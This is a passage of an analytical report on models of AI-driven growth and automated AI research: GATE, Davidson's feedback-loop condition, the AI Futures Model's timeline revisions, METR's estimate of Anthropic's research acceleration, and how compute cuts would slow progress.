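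Adding 10% to the stock of chips in a year costs about a third more than the chips' ordinary price. Adding 50% costs nearly four times the ordinary price, and adding 100% costs ten times. If a planner who is already doubling the stock in a year spends a hundred times as much, they get only about four times as many chips. These adjustment costs represent the difficulty of expanding a supply chain that depends on specialised machines and materials, and they prevent the planner from reaching full automation immediately through unlimited spending.

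The default costs may be too high. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Including replacements for worn-out chips, that pace implies purchases of about one and a half times the stock each year, which under the formula would cost roughly twenty times the ordinary amount. Companies have paid high prices for AI chips, but not nearly that high. Chipmakers may have avoided some of the cost by moving factory capacity from other products to AI, which they can't do indefinitely.

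### Software research in GATE

*GATE* uses the growth law for software with dollars of research spending in place of research effort. Its default exponents are 0.14 on spending and 0.32 on difficulty:

growth rate of S = θ × (spending)^0.14 / S^0.32 × (share of possible progress still left)

The last factor falls from one to zero as software approaches a ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. The documentation gives two values for the default ceiling, four and five orders of magnitude above the 2025 level, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

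In this equation, extra spending speeds up algorithmic progress only slightly. Software initially improves by 70% a year on a budget of $5 billion, and if the planner spends a hundred times as much, the pace rises by a factor of only 1.9 (100^0.14). Once software is ten times as efficient, the difficulty term cuts the pace by about half, and the ceiling cuts it further. The exponent on spending is low because Epoch AI took 0.4, the estimate for human researchers on the Stockfish chess program, and multiplied it by 0.35 to allow for the weak link between a research budget and the amount of research labour it buys. This adjustment lowers the ratio of the exponents from 1.25 for labour to about 0.44 for money.

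That adjustment makes sense while the money has to attract scarce human researchers, but much less once a company can buy research from AI, because the same budget then pays for more AI researchers every time software improves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) groups *GATE* with Davidson's model as attempts to estimate how much automated AI research would shorten timelines. In *GATE*, however, AI does no research itself and speeds it up only indirectly. AI raises output, the planner spends some of the extra output on research, and the equation turns this spending into slightly faster progress.

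The simulation also advances in one-year steps, which are too coarse to show an acceleration that happens within months. *GATE* is therefore poorly suited to estimating how much an automated laboratory would bring forward the arrival date, although it is useful for studying investment.

### What GATE's default run is good for

How soon AI can do every task in *GATE* depends mostly on the T and Δ that the user chooses and on how much the planner invests. By default, the planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls unrealistic. Actual spending on AI computing at the start of the simulation was about $200 billion a year. The planner spends so much partly because it knows in advance that AI will eventually do all the work. Real investors don't know this, and they could not collect all of the benefits even if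 they did.

In Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, economic growth under the default settings accelerates sharply within five years of the simulation's start in 2025. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, Epoch AI's threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. A date from this run is better evidence of what a fully informed planner could achieve than of when AI will substitute for labour, and Epoch AI warns readers to interpret the outcomes carefully.

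A short calculation shows why partial automation has such a large effect. *GATE* treats tasks as complements, with the substitution parameter ρ set to −0.65, and by default moves displaced workers to tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, the economy's total labour input could rise to at most 2.5 times its original level. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 345 times. In a version where displaced workers can't change jobs, the limit at 30% would be only about 1.7 times.

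Epoch AI built two optional features to make the planner more realistic. One makes the planner undervalue research, as private companies do when others benefit from their discoveries. The planner then follows its original plan even when research yields more than it expected. The other makes the planner consider that automation might stall at, say, 60% of tasks, and revise this belief as AI improves. This uncertainty makes the planner spend more cautiously, but the *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes runs in which it still reinvests over a fifth of output. The stall never happens, because the true path in every version ends in full automation.

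*GATE* also leaves out constraints that would delay automation. It sets no limit on training data and assumes AI programs can replace physical labour without robots. It omits delays in moving data between chips, which could start to severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. However, it also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, so AI scientists cannot make the rest of the economy more productive. Epoch AI's report lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

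### When automating research overcomes diminishing returns

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for growth that keeps accelerating, whereas a simulation gives one path for each set of inputs. Their model combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips help to improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more of both. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

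A simplified version, with a constant number of human workers, shows how the loops add up. The amount of AI labour in the world depends on software efficiency, on how much computation a dollar buys and on how many dollars go into chips. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by f_S%, and software efficiency eventually rises by r_S × f_S%. Hardware efficiency rises by r_H × f_H% for the same reason. If AI also does a share f_Y of the tasks in producing goods, output rises by f_Y% once the economy has reinvested, and spending on chips rises with it. The original 1% has then led to a further increase in AI labour of

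r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + f_Y percent

If this sum is above 1, every increase in AI labour leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the increases get smaller, and growth settles at a steady rate.

*GATE* uses estimates of 1.25 for r_S and 5.2 for r_H. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum passes 1 when that share reaches about 13%. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold for their full model and find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. In the simplified version, automating a task in hardware research counts about five times as much as automating one in goods production, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. Hardware research has this much weight because chips have historically improved a great deal for each increase in research effort.

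The condition also shows that automating other parts of the economy could make progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose AI does all software research, but r_S is 0.83, as Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would gradually slow. If AI also did about 3% of the tasks in hardware research and in producing goods, the sum would rise above 1. An estimate of r slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence against accelerating progress, unless something also stops the number or quality of chips from growing.

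Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity, the moment at which the equations give infinite output. In their illustrative simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and the singularity comes within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks between tasks. It also assumes that work can be divided among any number of researchers, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* calls implausible. The six-year result is therefore better read as an indication of how strong the feedback loops could be than as a forecast.

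### How fast automation has to advance when tasks are complements

The 13% threshold depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. If tasks are complements instead, AI labour contributes less as it becomes more abundant. A company with a million AI programmers and ten people who decide what to build gains almost nothing from another million programmers. In the simplified condition, the values of f fall towards zero, the sum drops below 1 and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI. They also find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

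How fast automation must proceed depends on ρ. With *GATE*'s value of −0.65 and unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, total labour input rises about 5.8-fold each time the share of tasks that still needs people halves. Suppose the same value holds for software research, r is 1.25 and the number of human researchers stays constant. The share of research tasks that needs people must then fall by about 29% a year to keep software improving threefold a year, or by about 43% a year to keep it improving sixfold. These rates keep progress steady, and for it to accelerate, the percentage fall must itself increase each year.

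*GATE* and Davidson's simulation both have this acceleration built in. Suppose AI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, the share rises linearly as in *GATE*, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The share left to people then falls by 20 percentage points a year, from 80% to zero in four years. It shrinks by a quarter in the first year, a third in the second, half in the third and completely in the fourth, so the bottleneck disappears just when it would otherwise have become severe.

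The last tasks could be much harder than that. If every halving of the human share took another order of magnitude of effective compute, the same pace of algorithmic research would bring AI to 95% of tasks in four years but never quite to all of them. The human share would shrink by the same proportion every year unless effective compute began to grow faster. Forecasters can estimate how much effective compute the early tasks take from the systems that already do them, but they have no such evidence about the last few per cent.

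## How much AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 AI companies were using their own models heavily in research, so forecasters could estimate how much AI speeds up research partly from observation. The size of the speed-up affects when AI can substitute for human labour, and it is also some evidence of how close AI is to doing the research without people.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, focuses on research at a leading AI company, while Davidson's model and *GATE* cover the whole economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superhuman AI into three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and an intelligence explosion. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them.

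In simplified form, the model calculates research effort as

research effort = number of experiments × average value of an experiment

In the model, the number of experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which are complements. The average value of an experiment depends on research taste. Research effort makes software more efficient, but each gain is harder to find than the last. More efficient software and more training compute produce a more capable AI, which writes code faster and chooses experiments better, and the cycle repeats.

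Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much coding labour but no more chips. If labour and chips have equal weights and ρ is −0.5, the company can run only 2.3 times as many experiments, and more coding labour could never raise this above four times. If AI also chooses experiments that are twice as valuable on average, research effort doubles again on the same chips. Taste in choosing experiments therefore matters more than coding once programs are waiting for chips, and a company could automate all its coding and still need people to direct the research.

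The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second ends with the SAR. The model also calculates how much AI speeds up overall progress at each date. The AI Futures Project has used the model to simulate cuts in computing power.

### Forecasts before November 2026

At first the AI Futures Project estimated the effective compute needed for an AC from METR's time horizon. A forecaster had to choose a growth rate for the time horizon and the length of coding task an AI must be able to complete before it could replace the engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the AC moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026, and that Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar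 amount.

The April change had two main causes. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon an AC needs, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, AI would reach the lower requirement about six months sooner.

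By August the group had found serious weaknesses in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until the uplift reaches an AC's level.

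This method depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median was 2, with 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He had to reconcile METR's experiments, which gave 1.04 to 1.2, with an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. As an invented example, suppose the AC requires an uplift of 17 and the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every six months. The AC then arrives in a little over three years if the present uplift is 1.2, in two years if it is 2, and in about 15 months if it is 4.

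The timelines forecast in August were only slightly shorter than the previous ones. Kokotajlo, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Actual progress also seemed slower than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July.

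### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

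Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

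An important part of this evidence comes from unreleased models, which METR could date by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The newer internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible, whereas an outsider who sees only released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Including the internal models also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

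The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

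A slow start would raise the ratio considerably. If Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13 points a year, the ratio is about 1.5, even though the later rate is the same.

Benchmarks also measure very strong models poorly. Anthropic's models increasingly score near the top of the available tests, which leaves little room to record further improvement and could hide some of the acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too. A model can also improve faster at tasks with clear answers than at deciding which problem to work on. The index is therefore good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, but any exact figure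 drawn from it is only weakly supported.

### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, which had been a leading alternative explanation, is not the cause. When Mythos Preview scored unusually well, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with more compute than its usual trend implied, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. The post also suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models for its own benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

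METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they try far more of them.

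Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. A new direction in human research can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by itself. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent acceleration is in addition to the one in 2024. But a similar shift in human research could have happened again in late 2025.

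The 80% figure is for October 2026, while the 1.9-fold rate is an average since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew during that year, the pace in October 2026 was probably above the average. METR's data cannot show this clearly, because a company releases only a few strong models a year.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see all of it.

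Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An outsider cannot tell whether this means that compute for experiments is plentiful, that small experiments are informative, or only that no limit has appeared yet. These missing details are especially important for forecasts because each possibility implies a very different outcome when the amount of AI labour grows another hundredfold.

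METR also had incomplete access. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and researching safety.

A second METR document shows how much difference access to a company's private figures can make. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's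 early-warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the required speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the missing evidence.

First, Cotra works out how much faster algorithms must improve. Overall progress here means growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. With s as the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms,

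required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / s

If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are both uncertain. The rates measured up to 2025 give similar results. With compute growing fourfold a year, the factor is about 3.3 if algorithms previously improved threefold a year and about 2.8 if they improved sixfold.

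This step also assumes that a point on the capability index always represents the same proportional increase in effective compute. If newer training methods raise benchmark scores with unusually little compute, the score could rise twice as fast while effective compute, measured another way, rises more slowly.

Second, Cotra converts faster algorithmic progress into extra labour by assuming a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. Research effort then grows as the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. This result depends strongly on the assumed function.

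| How labour and experiment compute combine | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | Labour needed for 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, two-thirds weight on labour | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| Cobb-Douglas, one-third weight on labour | 8× | 27× |
| CES with ρ = −0.2, equal weights | 4.5× | 12× |
| CES with ρ = −0.5, equal weights | 5.8× | 42× |

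Ho and Whitfill inferred the one-third weight from OpenAI's spending. With that weight, Anthropic's researchers would have to be 27 times as fast to reach the upper figure, which is hard to believe. Either labour's weight is more than one-third at Anthropic, or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Third, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of people still grows at the old rate, so the boost from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary labour uplift would be about 10 after several months, but considers much higher or lower values plausible.

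The growth law shows how uncertain this last adjustment is. Suppose r and λ are both 1, algorithms used to improve threefold a year, and AI has made them improve 2.5 times as fast. Under Cotra's equal weights, the labour uplift needed for this speed-up is about 6 at first, about 14 after three months, and more than 30 after six months. A tenfold uplift is therefore consistent with the speed-up if AI has driven it for only a few months, or if ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than in this example.

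Cotra defines a tenfold uplift as every researcher doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, who would need to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work. The definition also explains why a tenfold uplift only doubles overall progress.

### Measurements of research productivity

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. Brinsa reports that in informal polls on the company's internal chat in October 2026, they estimated on average that its best internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold. Cotra notes that this fits the calculation well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and people who feel ten times faster may be spending some of the saved time on work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

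METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected to a claimed fourfold productivity gain in April 2026. If the claim were literally true, Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely at the time.

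Controlled experiments can avoid this problem, but METR's have become harder to run. In its early 2025 study, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reports some evidence of a speed-up in a later round, but METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were also less willing to work without it. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure the time they spent on each task.

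Code output has the opposite bias. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI coding tools. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. A model can also write long programs for experiments that turn out to be useless.

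Running Cotra's first two steps backwards gives a rough check on these figures. A labour uplift of 2, Kokotajlo's estimate in August, would speed up algorithmic progress by about 40%. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, that would speed up overall progress by about 20%, and an uplift of 4 would speed it up by 50%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That corresponds to a labour uplift between about 1.7 and 2.6. So METR's estimate is surprising mainly because it implies that AI helps researchers several times as much as careful observers had thought.

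### The revised forecasts

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR published its assessment. They estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure follows from METR's numbers, in which progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Their estimate puts the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

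All the team's forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The team based them on several methods, which give the following dates for a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
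| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of accelerating software progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The taste extrapolation gives the earlier or the later date depending on whether the team allows for uncertainty about the model's inputs. This method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. It still gives a date in 2027 because the recent pace is already so high. The forecast would therefore be much earlier than the August one even if the doubling at Anthropic were a one-time jump. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes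 a similar argument for a broader target, and estimates that AI could surpass people in every cognitive field as early as 2028 or 2029 if the jump happens only once.

The labour extrapolation gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative because it leaves out how automation speeds up the development of better AI. But staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

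For the filtered model, the team ran the AI Futures Model with its existing range of inputs and discarded every run in which the speed-up did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI usually already had good research taste. In the median case, AI in September 2026 chose experiments as well as a median human researcher. The remaining runs also include further acceleration from automation, which the straight-line extrapolation leaves out, so a SAR arrives five to seven months sooner.

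The filter keeps only a small and unusual part of the model's original predictions. If a weather model gave a 4% chance of a storm and the storm came, its few stormy runs might be a good guide to what happens next, or the model might be wrong about storms. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong in some way, but they did not find a clear explanation in their preliminary analysis. The February 2027 date therefore deserves less weight than their broader forecast.

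The dates predicted by the filtered runs also depend on how AI reached the present speed-up. They moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most runs that reach 1.7 in November rise even more steeply.

METR's estimate is uncertain too, and a surprising measurement should not fully replace an earlier forecast. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The chance then rises to about 29%, or to about 68% if the findings are fifty times as likely. The evidence that Anthropic removed could justify the higher ratio for METR's staff, but outsiders have to decide how far to trust their judgement.

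The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic, and several use either METR's estimate or reports from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's scores before October 2025 were unusually low, more than one method would give dates that are too early. The extrapolation of task automation depends less on METR's estimate, but it uses Anthropic's own classification of how far AI has automated each task.

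In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts most of the evidence but not the full revision. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Small errors in the estimated rate of acceleration can also move the predicted date a long way.

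Cotra describes an even faster possibility, in which AI speeds up research and the resulting AI speeds it up more. A simple extrapolation of this gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson's simple model gives about the same result, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. METR's measurement does not test that condition, because it shows only that progress was faster in one year at one company, while compute was still growing. An r of 0.8 could produce the same doubling in the first year as an r of 1.5, because the two cases differ mainly in what happens afterwards.

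## How far less computing power would delay arrival

Anthropic's progress sped up while its stock of chips was still growing. If that growth stopped, training would slow, and so would algorithmic research, because experiments and AI researchers also run on chips.

Slower growth in computing power delays AI more if it also slows algorithmic research. For a gap of six orders of magnitude, the waiting-time formula gives a wait of 5.6 years if compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The wait is 7.7 years if compute grows only twofold a year, half the rate in logarithmic terms, and algorithmic progress is unaffected. It is 11.1 years if algorithmic progress also falls to half its rate.

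How long the delay is also depends on how computing power is limited. A company's stock of chips might grow more slowly, a government might take most of it away at once, or a regulator might cap how much of it the company uses for research.

### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues modelled the first case by assuming that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. Under the semi-endogenous growth law, algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing r times as fast as experiment compute. They also assume that experiments and training keep constant shares of a company's research compute. Their equation for METR's time horizon becomes

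growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Because γ and r are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust to a new rate of compute growth within months to a year or so, because the inputs are growing quickly.

The assumption rules out a software-only explosion, since a million extra AI researchers would add nothing without more chips for experiments. The model is therefore accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or else only until such an explosion begins. METR's finding that AI has probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that labour matters too. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour has been growing much faster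 than human staff, so including it could reduce the slowdown further, although slower compute growth would also mean fewer AI researchers.

One illustration of the delay uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. This slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delays are also longer if each increase in compute adds less to the time horizon than the last, as the data weakly suggest. In that case, AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

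These dates assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every four. Faster progress before the slowdown greatly shortens the delay. Suppose a target is ten doublings away and compute growth halves after three years. At seven months per doubling, AI arrives in almost nine years instead of a little under six. At four months per doubling, nine of the ten doublings are complete when the slowdown starts, so AI arrives only four months late.

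Compute growth may slow even if nobody restricts it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain it. If the stock would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, this lowers its growth to about 2.4-fold a year, which is 38% slower in logarithmic terms. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the time horizon would also grow 38% more slowly. A laboratory could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, so its algorithmic progress could slow before the growth of its training runs did.

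### A sudden tenfold cut

Davidson's model, *GATE* and the AI Futures Model were not built to handle a sudden 90% cut in a company's research compute, meaning the chips it uses to run experiments and AI researchers and to train new models. They multiply all the training compute a developer has accumulated by the efficiency of its current software. If a forecaster divides the accumulated compute by ten, the company's best AI instantly becomes much weaker in the forecast, although the AI itself has not changed. If the forecaster only slows the growth of accumulated compute, the forecast treats each new algorithm as if it also improved training runs that finished years ago, so the cut appears to do little harm.

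A more realistic model applies better software only to the computation a company does from then on. Let T be the raw training compute the company uses each year, S its software efficiency and Q the effective compute it has accumulated. The company adds T × S to Q each year, so

pace of progress = T × S / Q

The cut then works through these steps:

1. T falls tenfold, so the pace immediately falls tenfold.
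2. Software keeps improving, so each year's training adds more effective compute than the last. The pace recovers until Q grows at the same rate as S.
3. After that, the company progresses N times more slowly than a company that kept all its chips. Rearranging the equation gives S = pace × Q / T. To reach the same Q with a tenth of the chips and 1/N of the pace, the company needs software 10/N times as efficient.
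4. The cut reduces research effort by a factor f. Further software gains are also harder to find, because the company must work with software that is already 10/N times as efficient. With difficulty exponent b, this slows research by another factor of (10/N)^b.

The total slowdown is therefore N = f × (10/N)^b, or

N = (f × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b))

If f is 2.5 and b is 1, the slowdown N is the square root of 25, which is 5. At any level of capability, the company has 2.5 times less research effort and needs software twice as efficient, which makes further gains twice as hard to find. If ideas hardly get harder to find, b is close to zero and the slowdown is close to f. If they get harder very quickly, the company can do little to make up for having fewer chips, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

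Simulations with the AI Futures Model, adjusted in this way, give a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The model's estimate of how much research depends on experiment compute comes from a poll of AI researchers. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown is about 5, probably because people still do more of the work at that point and don't need chips to do it.

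A slowdown of 6 means that progress that would have taken one year takes six. In this comparison, neither company gets any more chips after the date of the cut. If the other company kept adding chips, the gap would be wider. The model also treats training as one continuous run, so it leaves out the time needed to train a new model from scratch, which would be much longer with a tenth of the chips.

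A simpler calculation for a fivefold cut gives a similar answer. Suppose that labour and experiment compute have equal weights and AI does all the research. Five times less experiment compute slows research by a factor of 5^0.5. The company also has five times fewer AI researchers, but they duplicate each other's work less, so the loss of labour slows research by a factor of only 5^0.25. Together, these make research about 3.3 (5^0.75) times slower. The survey of researchers for *AI 2027* implies nearly the same total exponent. The true slowdown could be slightly larger, because experiments may matter more once AI does all the research, and because the remaining AI researchers might have to run more slowly.

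The formula for N gives about 3.1 for a fivefold cut in compute if research effort depends on compute as strongly as in the example above. The simpler calculation gives 5.6 for a tenfold cut, close to the simulated median. The agreement is partly luck, because the simpler calculation leaves out both the smaller training runs and the need for more efficient software. But both methods suggest that a large cut in compute slows progress by a somewhat smaller factor than the cut itself.

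### Barnett's count of innovations

Some evidence suggests that compute matters much less for algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was. He then examined how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap.

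About half of the innovations would have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematical operations more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, took negligible compute, but researchers tested it on the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

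Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The transformer supports this. It may be the most valuable innovation on the list, and its inventors used a single machine whose eight chips together had about a hundredth of the power of eight H100s.

A cut in compute can slow a laboratory's discoveries even if it still has enough for any one of them. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 small experiments a year, and 20 of them produce a useful method. After a tenfold cut, it can run only 100. Each of the 20 successful experiments would still fit within the budget, but the laboratory doesn't know in advance which ones they are. It could choose its experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early, so it would probably find more than two useful methods a year, but fewer than 20.

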